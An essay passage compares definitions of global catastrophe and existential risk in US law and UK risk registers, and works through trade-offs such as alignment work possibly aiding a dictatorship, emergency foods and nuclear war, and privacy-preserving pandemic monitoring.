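The U.S. Code defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. An AI takeover that left everyone alive would therefore not be an existential risk under federal law, though it might be a global catastrophic one.

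The law's examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. A permanent dictatorship could arguably set back civilisation, but it is not on the list. Congress also ordered an assessment of these threats, which Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried out at RAND. It covers the next 30 years, which is much better suited to assessing sudden disasters than a slow loss of values.

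An event that the UK government rates as catastrophic can fall far below every threshold that researchers use for global catastrophes. The government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) lists emergencies that could affect the country and its interests. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a level 5, or catastrophic, rating covers risks such as a pandemic, a national power cut and a failure of the water supply. A "moderate" rating, two levels lower, means up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

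The register covers only the next two years for malicious risks and five years for others. It uses a "reasonable worst case" for each risk and leaves out highly unlikely extremes, which is sensible for decisions such as how many ambulances to buy. But this method excludes most extinction risk, because extinction in any five-year period is very unlikely.

The UK government assesses slower risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them and treats both AI and climate change as chronic. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. That category suits the gradual effects of automation, but a sudden loss of control would be an acute emergency.

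### What each definition leads researchers to neglect

Researchers who count only extinction as a catastrophe study how the last survivors might die, and have little reason to study food rationing or trade during a famine. Those who count mass death study crops and soot, but often stop once they have estimated the death toll. Researchers study the chance of recovery much less, although nuclear war's rank as an existential risk depends on it.

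A threshold can also exclude whole subjects from consideration. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask its 2022 forecasters about accidents at nuclear power plants, dirty bombs or the accidental detonation of a weapon, because its experts did not consider them plausible causes of a global catastrophe. That was reasonable for the tournament, but such events could still kill many people or help start a war.

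People who define catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential study dictatorship, AI successors and changing values, which don't show up in death counts. They have less data, so their conclusions depend more on argument. They may also overlook ordinary ways to save lives, because even a billion deaths can look small compared with an enormous future.

The public's choice of definition seems easy to influence. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

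### Projects that help on one measure and harm on another

The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example prevents extinction but makes the future permanently worse. Ordinary projects can involve similar trade-offs.

Alignment could help a dictator, who also needs AI systems that obey. In the budget example, $100 million of alignment work reduces existential risk from AI takeover by 150 in a million. If the same work raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 0.3% to 0.315%, it would cancel that reduction. The work would still reduce the risks of extinction and mass death. Funding safeguards against power grabs as well would ease the trade-off.

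Emergency foods might make leaders less afraid of nuclear winter and so more willing to risk a war. Suppose the foods raise the chance of a nuclear war from 5% to 5.5%, but cut the share of wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity from 60% to 30%. The chance of mass death falls from 3% to 1.65%, so the foods are worth having under a collapse-based definition. If 1% of wars caused extinction with or without the foods, the extinction risk would rise from 0.05% to 0.055%. In practice the foods would probably help the last survivors too, and making extinction about 9% less likely after each war would be enough to offset the extra wars.

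Pandemic monitoring can avoid a similar conflict if its designers choose the method carefully. A system that tracks everyone's movements and contacts could find outbreaks quickly, but it would also help a government find its opponents. Testing wastewater can reveal a new pathogen without identifying who carries it.
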